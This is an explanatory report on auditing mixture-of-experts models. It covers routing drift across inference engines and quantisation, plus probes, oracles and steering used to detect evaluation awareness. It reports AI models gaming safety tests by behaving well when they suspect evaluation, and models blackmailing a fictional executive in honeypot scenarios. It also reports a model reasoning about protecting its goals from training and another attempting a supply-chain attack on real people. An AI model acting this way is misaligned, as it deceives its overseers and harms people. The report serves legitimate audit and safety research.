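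MoWE performs much worse than the standard MoE model. Its loss of 2.417, compared with 2.22, means about 22% higher perplexity. The standard model used only 3.3% more computation per token, but it had a third more parameters. MoWE slightly outperforms the dense model, but a developer choosing an architecture today would compare it with a standard MoE. All of these models are thousands of times smaller than the largest open-weight ones, and Mankash and colleagues' results don't show whether the gap between MoWE and the standard MoE would shrink or grow with size.

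## Checking that results hold for the model as it is served

Researchers usually label experts and train probes using the Transformers library at 16-bit precision. Users access the same model through serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, often with quantised weights and in a batch with other people's requests. The two programs compute slightly different numbers from the same weights. In a dense model these differences mostly stay small, but in an MoE model they can change which parameters process a token.

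### How rounding swaps an expert

Suppose a router keeps the top eight experts, and the eighth and ninth score 2.005 and 2.001. Most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/64 (about 0.016) between 2 and 4. Both scores round to 2.0, so the software has to break the tie, and two correct programs can do so differently. One may take the expert with the lower index, while the other takes whichever its sorting routine reaches first.

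Many systems avoid such ties by computing router scores at 32 bits, which distinguishes 2.005 from 2.001. But the router's input still comes from earlier layers that ran at lower precision. If another program adds up the same numbers in a different order, the ninth expert's score might come out as 2.006 instead of 2.001, a change of 0.25%, and the swap would still happen.

Swapping an expert can change which experts later layers use. When Xu and colleagues replaced two or three experts at once, at least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of cases on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 83.5% on Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Some of their swaps were between experts whose router scores were not close, so swaps caused by rounding probably affect later layers less often.

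Near-ties between the last selected expert and the next one are common. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the gap between their scores in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was 0.047 to 0.078, depending on the model and text, and 62% to 79% of decisions had a gap below 0.1. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding scores in that range could erase a typical gap.

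More experts make the problem worse. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared small models with the same total and active size but different numbers of experts. Early in training, near-ties made up 2.7% of routing decisions with eight experts and 23.3% with 64, because each place had more candidate experts. If finished models follow the same pattern, those with hundreds of experts per layer will be the hardest to reproduce exactly.

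### What differs between two setups

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that answers are unrepeatable mainly because batch size varies, although people often blame GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical results. But multiplying a row alone can give a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, because the GPU program divides up the sums differently.

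The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Batch size can change this order, and it depends on how many other people are using the server. The same prompt can therefore get different answers at busy and quiet times, even when the model always picks the most probable token.

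Batch-invariant GPU programs always add numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. *CoRun* gets a similar result with less overhead by padding every batch to a fixed size, so its GPU programs only have to give a request the same result at any position in the batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), both vLLM and SGLang offer batch-invariant modes, but a single request that needs such a mode can cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports a smaller slowdown in the Thinking Machines test, from 26 seconds by default to 42.

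That slowdown is usually acceptable in an audit. But if the operator leaves the mode off in production, the auditor gets repeatable results for a setup that users never encounter. Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same result when the number or type of GPUs changes, which *IsoMoE* (2026) lists as another cause of changed outputs.

Splitting a model over more GPUs changes where the work happens and the order in which the GPUs add partial results, but not the function they are meant to compute. Adding copies of busy experts doesn't change that function either, because the copies have identical weights. However, which copy processes a token can affect how many tokens each copy handles at once, and therefore the rounding.

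Capacity limits, by contrast, change the function the model computes. Some MoE systems give each expert a fixed number of places per batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an older routing method that goes through the whole batch in order, assigning every token's first choice before any second choices. If an expert has four places and is the first choice of five tokens, the fifth token is not processed by that expert, so its output depends on other tokens in the batch, which may belong to other users. vLLM's settings for building an MoE layer include no such per-expert limit, so this is probably a concern mainly with older or custom servers.

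| Difference between setups | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Batch size and companions | rounding |
| GPU programs, number and type of GPUs | rounding |
| Copies of busy experts | where the work happens, and rounding |
| Quantised weights | the weights themselves |
| Capacity limits | which experts contribute, depending on other requests |
| Fewer active experts, or experts removed | the model's computation on every affected token |

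Software defaults can matter more than any of this. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey by Pape and colleagues that ran identical weights in five inference engines. One distilled reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points, and the success rate of jailbreak attacks by 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues attribute part of the variation to default settings that users can correct and part to numerical drift. In Verma's own tests within a single engine, changing only the program that computes attention altered the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

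### How often two engines choose different experts

The best measurements come from research on reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang. They then ran the same text through Megatron, a training engine, and compared which experts the routers chose in each run.

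About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one of the model's 48 layers. If the differences were spread at random, a 10% rate would affect more than 99% of tokens, so the differences seem to cluster on certain tokens. An auditor who finds perfect agreement on a few tokens may have picked ones whose routing rarely differs.

Ma and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two engines, SGLang and Megatron, gave to each token. They estimated the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, at 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. These models differ in more than their use of experts, so a second test is more convincing. When the team made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the MoE model's estimate fell to 0.00075. Different expert choices therefore caused about half of the disagreement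 between the engines, and nearly all of the MoE model's excess over the dense model.

Matching numerical precision doesn't guarantee that the training and serving engines will route tokens identically. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to one expert per layer. Its developers chose precision settings carefully, but tokens near a routing boundary could still go to different experts in vLLM and in the training engine. The developers call replaying vLLM's routing choices during training the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning.

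### Quantised and trimmed versions

Quantisation sends many more tokens to different experts than a change of engine does. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and counted how many of the selected experts changed in an average layer.

| Model | Routed experts selected per layer | Swapped at 8 bits | Swapped at 4 bits | Increase in loss at 4 bits |
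|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.058 |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit weights cause about three times as many expert swaps as changing the engine between SGLang and Megatron, and 4-bit weights cause six to eight times as many. These ratios assume that each routing decision that differed between the engines involved one expert, and they are rough because the prompts were different. Felicio's measurements agree with the table. At 4 bits, 40% to 57% of routing decisions in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B involved at least one different expert.

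On OLMoE, nearly all the swaps involved experts ranked around eighth and ninth, and the top few almost never changed. Keeping the routers at 16 bits reduced the disagreement by only about a fifth, so most of it came from changes in the routers' inputs. Keeping them at 16 bits also slightly increased the model's loss, so a version with better routing agreement is not necessarily closer to the original in quality.

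Two studies measured how much of quantization's effect comes from these expert swaps. Sakthivel and colleagues ran OLMoE with its original weights but forced it to use the experts chosen by the 4-bit version. The swaps accounted for only 2.7% of the increase in loss, and damage to the weights accounted for the rest. Felicio counted changed next-token predictions, and held fixed both the choice of experts and their router weights. Routing accounted for 7% to 15% of the changes at 4 bits but 48% to 66% at 8 bits, where damage to the weights is much smaller. Some of the 8-bit share may come from exact ties between router scores, since the routers ran in bfloat16.

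*EAC-MoE* (2025), however, reports that Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B performed significantly worse when they kept their original weights but used the expert selection scores of their quantised versions. Mixtral runs only two experts per token, so selecting a different expert for one of them can replace a large part of a layer's output. The 2.7% figure comes from one model and one quantisation program, so an auditor shouldn't assume it holds for others.

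Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Many quantisation methods adjust the weights using a small set of sample texts, and *EAQuant* (2025) found that rarely used experts receive too little of this text. If an auditor suspects that such an expert supports a hidden behaviour, it is worth comparing the expert's outputs in the original and quantised models.

The model files also need checking. *GEMQ* (2026) improves quantised models by retraining their routers, which took less than a minute on three GPUs for Mixtral. An analysis of the original router matrix may not apply to the retrained version. A model that someone believes is quantised may also not be. Sakthivel and colleagues found that the quantisation library bitsandbytes skipped the packed experts in Transformers 5 without raising an error. They therefore kept an older version of Transformers and made their program stop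 if quantisation left any expert weight unchanged.

Some operators save time by running fewer experts per token than the developer intended. *SafeStart* (2026) is about the resulting loss of safety, and its main test keeps two thirds of the usual experts, such as six of eight. It also cites Szentmiklossy and colleagues, who showed that permanently compressing an MoE model makes it less safe. Refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, so a change that hardly affects a benchmark score could still affect whether the model refuses.

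Running fewer experts also changes the activations that a probe reads. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that doing so in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the output of MoE layers larger relative to the residual stream and changed later routing. A probe's alarm threshold may therefore be wrong with six experts running if it was set with eight.

### A protocol for comparing the setups

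The aim is to find out whether a result from the research setup still holds on the server, and if not, why. The check requires one set of prompts and two runs of the model, plus a few repeats.

1. Write down the exact model files, engine and version, type and number of GPUs, and how they share the model. Record the precision of the weights and router scores, the number of active experts, any extra expert copies, the limit on batch size, and which programs compute attention and the experts.
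2. Generate answers once on the server and save the token numbers. Run those same tokens through both setups. If each setup writes its own answer, the texts soon diverge and the comparison stops meaning anything.
3. Run each setup twice, changing only the batch size. The difference between these runs is the least that one can expect between setups.
4. Report how many expert choices agree, and how similar the residual stream vectors are at several layers.
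5. Replay the server's expert choices in the research setup and measure again.
6. Apply the original probes to the server's activations without retraining them, and write the expert labels again from a separate run.

The agreement figure in step 4 depends on what the team counts. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 expert choices per token. If six layers each swap one expert, 98.4% of choices agree, but only 87.5% of layers have exactly the same experts, and the token counts as changed. A report should give agreement by choice, by layer and by token. Jaccard distance, a common measure of how much two sets differ, also needs care when comparing models, because a single swap scores 0.22 when a model selects eight experts and 0.29 when it selects six.

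For the residual stream, cosine similarity shows whether two vectors a and b point the same way but ignores their lengths, so the relative error, ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖, should be reported too. Results on the worst 1% of tokens are more informative than the average because routing differences cluster. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts instead of single tokens, as Sakthivel and colleagues did.

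Sorting the disagreements by the score gap between the last selected expert and the next also helps separate rounding effects from mistakes. Rounding should cause swaps only where the gap is tiny. If experts also change where the gap is large, a mistake is the more likely cause, such as a missing selection bias or a different prompt template. Rebuilding a layer's output from its parts can catch some of these mistakes, but only within one setup.

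In the replay method of Ma and colleagues, the server supplies the set of experts R, while the second engine computes their weights from its own scores s:

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), summed over the experts j in R

Replay therefore removes differences in which experts run but not differences in their weights. If replay makes two setups agree closely, expert swaps caused most of the disagreement. If it changes little, the cause is elsewhere, such as in quantised weights or attention. A control run should replay the research setup's own expert choices, which ought to change nothing. In the test on OLMoE, this control reproduced the original loss to every printed digit.

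Replay works only if the record of the server's expert choices is complete. The reinforcement learning system described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) keeps these choices for whole multi-turn conversations, and an audit of an agent needs the same. A team should also report results without replay, because a replayed run combines the server's routing with the research software's arithmetic, and users never interact with that combination.

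### Which findings are likely to carry over

Ma, Felicio, Sakthivel and their colleagues measured expert choices and predictions, but not probes or expert labels. The points below are inferred from their results, and the last step of the protocol would test them.

Residual stream directions computed by averaging over many tokens should change little when the model runs on a different inference engine. If rounding errors are independent, averaging over 5,000 tokens makes them about 70 times smaller. Quantisation is less safe because it changes the weights in the same way for every token, and averaging doesn't remove a consistent shift. The direction may still work after quantisation, but the alarm threshold may need to be reset.

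Labels based on an expert's strongest contributions should also remain fairly reliable, since the highest-ranked experts seldom change. Statements about everything an expert processes are less reliable, because the router may have only narrowly selected it for many of its tokens. Counts of how often an expert runs probably change little between engines if the expert gains as many tokens as it loses, but a small difference in counts between two kinds of prompt could disappear.

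The most fragile findings concern one expert on one token, especially an expert that the router ranked last. A steering result that depends on a single narrow swap can be fragile for the same reason, so it is worth repeating at several batch sizes. An expert that never ran had no effect on the answer, but this holds only for the recorded run. Running a prompt again may use different experts, so an investigator who wants to explain an answer that a user received needs the expert choices the server saved at the time.

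## Auditing a mixture-of-experts model for hidden or unwanted behaviour

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. In early 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported signs of this in GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They also found that Kimi K2.5 often recognised tests, but did not find the same in smaller models. Both large models use the MoE design. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Checking or extending these findings therefore requires auditing an MoE model.

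### Questioning the model

Read and colleagues used honeypots, scenarios in which a model can do something harmful and apparently get away with it. In the best-known one, from Anthropic, the model handles a company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair, so the model could blackmail him. An auditor runs the scenario many times and counts how often the model resorts to blackmail and how often its written reasoning mentions that the situation may be a test.

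A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, and evaluation gaming when it behaves differently as a result. Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in roughly a quarter of the runs, judging from the team's chart, but it blackmailed the executive about as often in those runs as in the others, so it showed awareness without visible gaming. The team did see signs of gaming in GLM-5, which makes a low blackmail rate in that model weaker evidence of good behaviour.

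Comparing runs this way can mislead, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If Kimi K2.5 recognised the test in every run but mentioned it in only a quarter of them, an auditor could learn nothing about gaming from similar blackmail rates in the two groups. In another scenario, about an email on a company's funding, the same model mentioned a test in only about 7% of runs. It may have suspected a test less often, or the scenario may have been so artificial that the model had no need to reason about it.

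The wording of the prompt matters too. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on similar scenarios and found that most of them voiced almost no awareness of being evaluated. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on their own thinking from the models' prompts. The absence of voiced awareness in smaller models may therefore hold only for the prompts the team tried.

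An auditor can find out why a model misbehaves by changing one detail of the scenario at a time. *Why Did My Model Do That?* applies this method to models that expose a company's wrongdoing by email. The model under study wrote to a reporter in 29% of runs and to a regulator in 23%, less often than to people with money at stake. The researchers infer that the recipient's financial interest affected the decision, because a purely ethical motive should have produced more even rates. When they asked the model for its reasons, it endorsed many motives. Removing the ethical content from the scenario had the largest effect, but ethics was not the reason the model cited most often, so an auditor who relied on its explanations would have ranked the causes wrongly.

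A different approach is to make the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated working environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This reduces the need to suppress awareness of being tested inside the model.

An auditor can run all of these tests without knowing whether the model has experts. The design affects the results only through how the model is served, because heavy quantisation or running fewer experts can change the answers.

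### Size, training or architecture

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 may differ from the smaller models in size, training and architecture, so Read and colleagues' comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. Other evidence points mostly to training.

The most direct evidence comes from a single reinforcement learning run, in which the model's size and architecture stayed the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work with OpenAI's models, reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. In the same project, some of the training meant to improve o3's behaviour at least doubled its evaluation awareness. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar rise during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

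In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a later model in the GLM family, sometimes reasons without prompting that its actions could affect how future versions behave. Their best guess is that this habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. A model that reasons this way could behave well in training to keep its goals unchanged. In the cases they saw, though, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought were its developer's.

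There is less reason to attribute evaluation awareness to the MoE architecture. Neo Research tested three models with a version of Anthropic's scenarios, and The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports evaluation-awareness scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three come from families of large MoE models, so the design alone doesn't produce a high score. Dense models can also behave differently in tests, and Hua and colleagues trained one to do so in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*.

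Size is harder to rule out, because Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, and larger models usually reason better. A cleaner test would compare dense and MoE models that had the same later training, such as the Qwen3 family, and follow each through its checkpoints. However, models of that size may show too little awareness to compare.

### Probes and activation oracles

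A model's written reasoning may not reveal test awareness, so the next step is to look for it in the activations. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a linear probe can identify activations related to test awareness in several open reasoning models. The effect of that awareness on safety behaviour differed between models, so an auditor can't assume that a result from one model holds for another.

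The probe reads the residual stream, which has the same form in an MoE model as in a dense one, so the method doesn't have to change once the activations can be captured. AISI's plugin, vLLM-Lens, can run probes on GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 while they answer.

The Jacobian lens can reveal concepts that nobody thought of in advance, because it lists words the model is inclined to produce later, whereas a probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect. In a blackmail scenario, the lens listed "leverage" and "fake" before the model had written anything, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*.

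An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. The auditor captures a residual-stream vector, feeds it to the oracle in place of a word, and asks, for example, whether the model is treating the situation as a test. The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. For Kimi K2.5, this could mean storing another trillion parameters, unless the two models share weights and the oracle adds only a small trained part.

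According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic used an oracle on Claude in the blackmail scenario. Without any steering, the oracle indicated very high rates of awareness that Claude did not put into words.

That result may not show that the model itself represented the scenario as a test. The activations carry information about the scenario, so the oracle may have inferred that it was a test from details such as the executive's convenient secret. A partial check is to give the same transcript to an ordinary language model and ask whether it looks like a test. If that model answers yes just as often, the oracle has added little. A better check is whether the oracle's answers, across many different scenarios, predict the model's later behaviour more accurately than the ordinary model's answers do.

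In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a related tool, called an NLA, that turns activations into written explanations. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs pointed to cases in which the model thought it was being tested but did not say so. The team supported these findings with independent methods, which are needed because a fluent explanation can be wrong. It also released NLAs for some popular open models.

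All of these tools leave out the router. An oracle given only residual-stream vectors can't identify which experts ran, and would probably produce a confident guess if asked.

### Steering GLM-5

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Anthropic has used steering to do this and reported the results in its system cards. AISI's Model Transparency team repeated the method on GLM-5. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* is the most detailed account of the experiment, but it is labelled as AI-generated and gives no blackmail rates, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

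The team made each steering vector from a pair of sentences, one describing an evaluation and the other a real deployment. It added the vector at every layer while GLM-5 worked through the blackmail scenario. It also tested the steered model on mathematics and calling software functions, to check that steering hadn't broken it.

For comparison, the team built control vectors from sentences unrelated to tests. One pair of sentences differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top shelf or the bottom shelf. The resulting vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the vectors designed to suppress evaluation awareness. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it never did and often wrote that it was in a test.

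The shelf vector therefore changed awareness as well as behaviour. This fits the idea that awareness restrains GLM-5, since awareness and behaviour moved in opposite directions. But it undermines the claim that the evaluation vectors work because of their meaning. Perhaps GLM-5's behaviour in this scenario is so finely balanced that many kinds of intervention can shift it in either direction.

Smith reports two further complications. Increasing the strength of a vector did not always increase its effect. And a single vector could lower voiced awareness while also making GLM-5 less likely to misbehave in the runs where it voiced none. The overall blackmail rate mixes the two effects:

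rate = p · b₁ + (1 − p) · b₂

Here p is the share of runs with voiced awareness, b₁ is the blackmail rate in those runs and b₂ is the rate in the others. As an invented example, suppose p is 60%, b₁ is zero and b₂ is 50%, so the overall rate is 20%. Steering then lowers both p and b₂ to 20% and leaves b₁ at zero, so the overall rate falls to 16%. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that awareness had hidden nothing, although the unsteered model blackmailed the executive in half the runs where it didn't mention a test.

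### Why the choice of control matters

Anthropic, by contrast, found that random controls had much smaller effects than the most effective evaluation vector, according to the system card that Ivanov quotes. The two teams tested different models and may also have used different kinds of control.

A vector of random numbers steers a model only weakly. In a residual stream of 7,168 numbers, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√7168, or 0.012, so only about 1% of the vector's length lies along a direction that matters. A vector made from two English sentences lies among the directions the model uses for text. In a reader's replication under the post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, the original vector raised a power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while a random control raised it only to 24. A random control mainly shows that the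 model withstands noise. Vectors made from sentence pairs on unrelated subjects are a harder test, and a more relevant one for checking whether a vector's meaning explains its effect.

One such pair isn't enough, because control vectors vary in their effects. With 19 control vectors of the same length, added at the same layers, a target vector no different from them would have the largest effect one time in 20. Each condition also needs enough runs. If the true blackmail rate is 20%, a batch of 100 runs will usually give a rate between 12% and 28%.

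Another control is to add the same vector during an unrelated task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could detect a concept that researchers had added to its activations. To check whether the added vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, the researchers also added them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yes answers didn't rise. For the blackmail scenario, the equivalent would be to add the evaluation vector during ordinary office tasks and see whether the model becomes more reckless in general.

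Steering is likely to have side effects. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that a vector made from the difference between two sets of texts usually mixes several concepts. It cites an earlier case in which steering towards awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for traits such as openness, which have no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests, can still disturb a model's safety behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that a vector may also fail or have the opposite effect on some inputs.

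These explanations don't involve experts, but experts could add to the problem. Adding any vector can change the router scores, and therefore which experts are used, whatever the vector means. If this explains the shelf vector's effect, dense models should be less sensitive to unrelated vectors than GLM-5 is. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, give some reason to doubt this explanation. They studied steering for refusal and found that it works mainly through the attention blocks, which the MoE design doesn't change. The vectors changed what information moved between tokens but had little effect on which tokens attended to which.

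An auditor could test the expert explanation by steering GLM-5 with the shelf vector while replaying the routing from the unsteered run. Replay only works if both runs have the same tokens, so the auditor would have to use a fixed transcript that stops just before the model decides what to do, and compare the probabilities of the next words.

These findings weaken safety claims that rest on steering. If a steered model misbehaves more, the vector may have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, and if the model still behaves well, the vector may not have removed its awareness of being tested. A developer who claims that a model stays safe with this awareness suppressed should therefore show that the awareness fell, using a probe or an oracle as well as the model's written reasoning. According to Smith, the AISI team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation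 gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. The team also tried vectors that change what the model thinks the test is for, such as measuring capability instead of safety. In early results, these worked at least as well as vectors meant to hide that it was a test.

### Two odd results on DeepSeek-R1

Auditors who steer large reasoning models may also find that steering works only after the model has written its usual opening, as Goodfire saw in DeepSeek-R1. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Goodfire guesses that the usual opening was so common in training that R1 treats it as part of the prompt.

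The other effect was that R1 went back to its original behaviour when the researchers pushed some features too hard, and became incoherent only when they pushed harder still. Most models instead keep returning to the feature's subject and end up incoherent. In R1, a feature for answering quickly shortened the reasoning at moderate strengths, but stronger pushes brought the long reasoning back, and even stronger ones produced nonsense. Goodfire suspects that reasoning models learn to detect and correct their own confusion.

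These are early observations. Goodfire hadn't seen either effect in models without reasoning training, but it hadn't systematically studied how often they occur or why. No evidence ties them to the MoE design, and the researchers don't offer it as an explanation. Comparing R1 with two other kinds of model would help identify the cause. DeepSeek-V3 has R1's architecture but not its reasoning training, while the small dense models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers can reason but have no experts. If the dense models show the effects and V3 doesn't, reasoning training is the likely cause. Goodfire has since steered Kimi K2 Thinking during its reasoning, which shows that the method works on a trillion-parameter model but doesn't by itself identify the cause.

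Auditors should try several strengths and starting points before concluding that a direction has no effect. An auditor who tested R1 at only one high strength could have seen it return to normal behaviour and wrongly concluded that the feature did nothing. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that resistance to steering could grow quickly, as evaluation awareness did, although its author would like better experiments on larger models.

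### Testing the auditor with planted behaviours

Auditors of real models seldom learn whether they missed something, so researchers train a model to have a known hidden behaviour and check whether a method finds it. Hua and colleagues, for example, trained a dense model on documents which said, among other things, that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not in deployment. They knew what the model should do in deployment, so they could check that steering brought that behaviour out. The blackmail scenario doesn't allow this check because the correct result isn't known.

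*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* used Llama Nemotron 49B, so its test involved no router. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread paper reports results from an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model. Agents with NLAs did better than those without, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Before applying such a score to GLM-5, an auditor should check which model the benchmark uses. Success on a dense model is good evidence for a method that reads the residual stream, but no evidence that anyone could find a behaviour that depends on one rarely used expert.

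That kind of behaviour would be easy to miss. Suppose an expert runs on 0.3% of tokens, a tenth of the average for an expert in DeepSeek-V3. If tokens reached it at random, it would not run at all in more than half of 200-token texts. A probe on the residual stream would have nothing to detect in those texts, and an SAE trained on ordinary text might have no feature for what the expert adds.

A useful MoE benchmark would plant the same behaviour in three copies of a model. The builders would train only the attention blocks in the first copy, all the experts in the second, and a single rarely used expert in the third. Auditors would not know which copy they had. If they found the behaviour equally often in all three, existing methods would be good enough. If they did worse on the third, the gap would show how much expert-level methods could add. The builders would need to confirm that the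 behaviour depends on the part they trained, because training one expert can also change the routing in later layers.

To test an expert that ran more often in the blackmail runs, an auditor would switch it off and compare the effect with that of switching off several other experts that run about as often. Removing any frequently used expert may change the model's behaviour, so the test needs these controls, just as steering needs control vectors. Until someone runs such a test, expert-level findings should support an audit's conclusions but not be the only evidence for them.

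### Closed models

Developers can use all of these methods on their own models, and a few have published examples. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe one from OpenAI. They wanted to find the SAE features that cause a bad answer. Testing each feature by steering would take too long, since they typically use an SAE with two million features. They estimate each feature's contribution at each token of the prompt instead:

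δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at that token, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. If g · d is −0.2 and the activation along d is 4 above average, then δ is 0.8. Setting the feature to its average value would therefore raise the loss by about 0.8 and make the answer about 2.2 times less likely. The researchers calculate δ for a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, take the difference, and average it over many pairs.

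In one case, a model that OpenAI had trained to give wrong health information became misaligned more broadly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers, picked the 100 features with the largest differences and steered with each. This set contained more features that changed the behaviour than the set of 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. They also compared the effects with those of random features. In a second case, they used 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature came first in both cases. Steering a normal model with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

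The researchers call this feature "provocative" because it is active on heated political writing and steering with it makes the text aggressive. Finding such a feature is useful for debugging, but a feature can strongly affect a model's behaviour without being a hidden goal. For example, a model pushed towards extreme language may score badly on many tests.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not name the model or its architecture, both of which an outside reader needs to know. Gradients do not capture switches between experts, so if a feature in an MoE model causes bad answers by sending tokens to a different expert, it could get a low score and never reach the steering stage, where its effect would show.

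Outside auditors usually have much less to work with, but AISI was able to investigate a July 2026 incident without activations. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, read the model's reasoning and asked it about the limits of its task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

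Reading Mythos 5's reasoning could not show whether the model really treated its targets as simulated or only wrote that it did. Probes might help answer that, but they need access to the model's internals. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's research requires model weights, which only open models provide to everyone. An outside auditor of a closed model has to negotiate for equivalent access.

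| What to request | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Total and active parameters, experts per layer and per token, shared experts, the routing rule | shows whether expert-level questions arise and what the routing weights mean |
| Residual-stream activations at chosen layers, during real conversations | allows probes and oracles |
| The ability to add vectors, including the auditor's own controls | allows independent steering tests |
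| Expert numbers and weights for each token | shows whether steering changed the routing, and which experts to examine |
| Model version, precision, inference engine and number of active experts in production | shows whether users get the model that the auditor tested |
| The base model and checkpoints from later training | shows when a behaviour appeared |

Developers may refuse, for commercial reasons, to share raw activations or the layout of their models, but they can still run the auditor's code on their own servers and return only the results. The auditor should then choose the control prompts and vectors, and should not tell the developer in advance which ones are controls. The auditor can also send the same prompts to the public service and to the test server. Large differences in the answers would suggest that the two run different versions of the model. The developer of a dense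 model should state that it is dense, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether routing data was withheld or never existed.

Of the things an auditor might request, a developer is most likely to overlook training checkpoints. Højmark and Newman argue that the reasoning they saw in GLM-5.3 needs study throughout training, because a model that behaves well to avoid being changed is most dangerous during training. An audit of only the finished model could come too late to detect this reasoning.

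### A checklist for judging an audit report

A reader can use these points to decide how much weight an audit of an MoE model deserves.

1. The report names the exact model version and how the server ran it, including the precision of the weights and the number of active experts.
2. It gives the number of runs behind every rate, and the uncertainty.
3. It separates what the model wrote about being tested from what probes or oracles indicated, and reports how the model behaved in each group of runs.
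4. Any oracle's answers come with a comparison against a model that saw only the text.
5. Steering results cover several strengths, and several control vectors made from unrelated sentences, with all the results shown.
6. The auditors recorded routing during steering, or they say that they did not and make no claims about which component caused the effect.
7. Claims about a single expert rest on switching it off, with other experts of similar use as controls.
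8. The auditors tried their methods on a planted behaviour, and the report says whether that model was dense or MoE.
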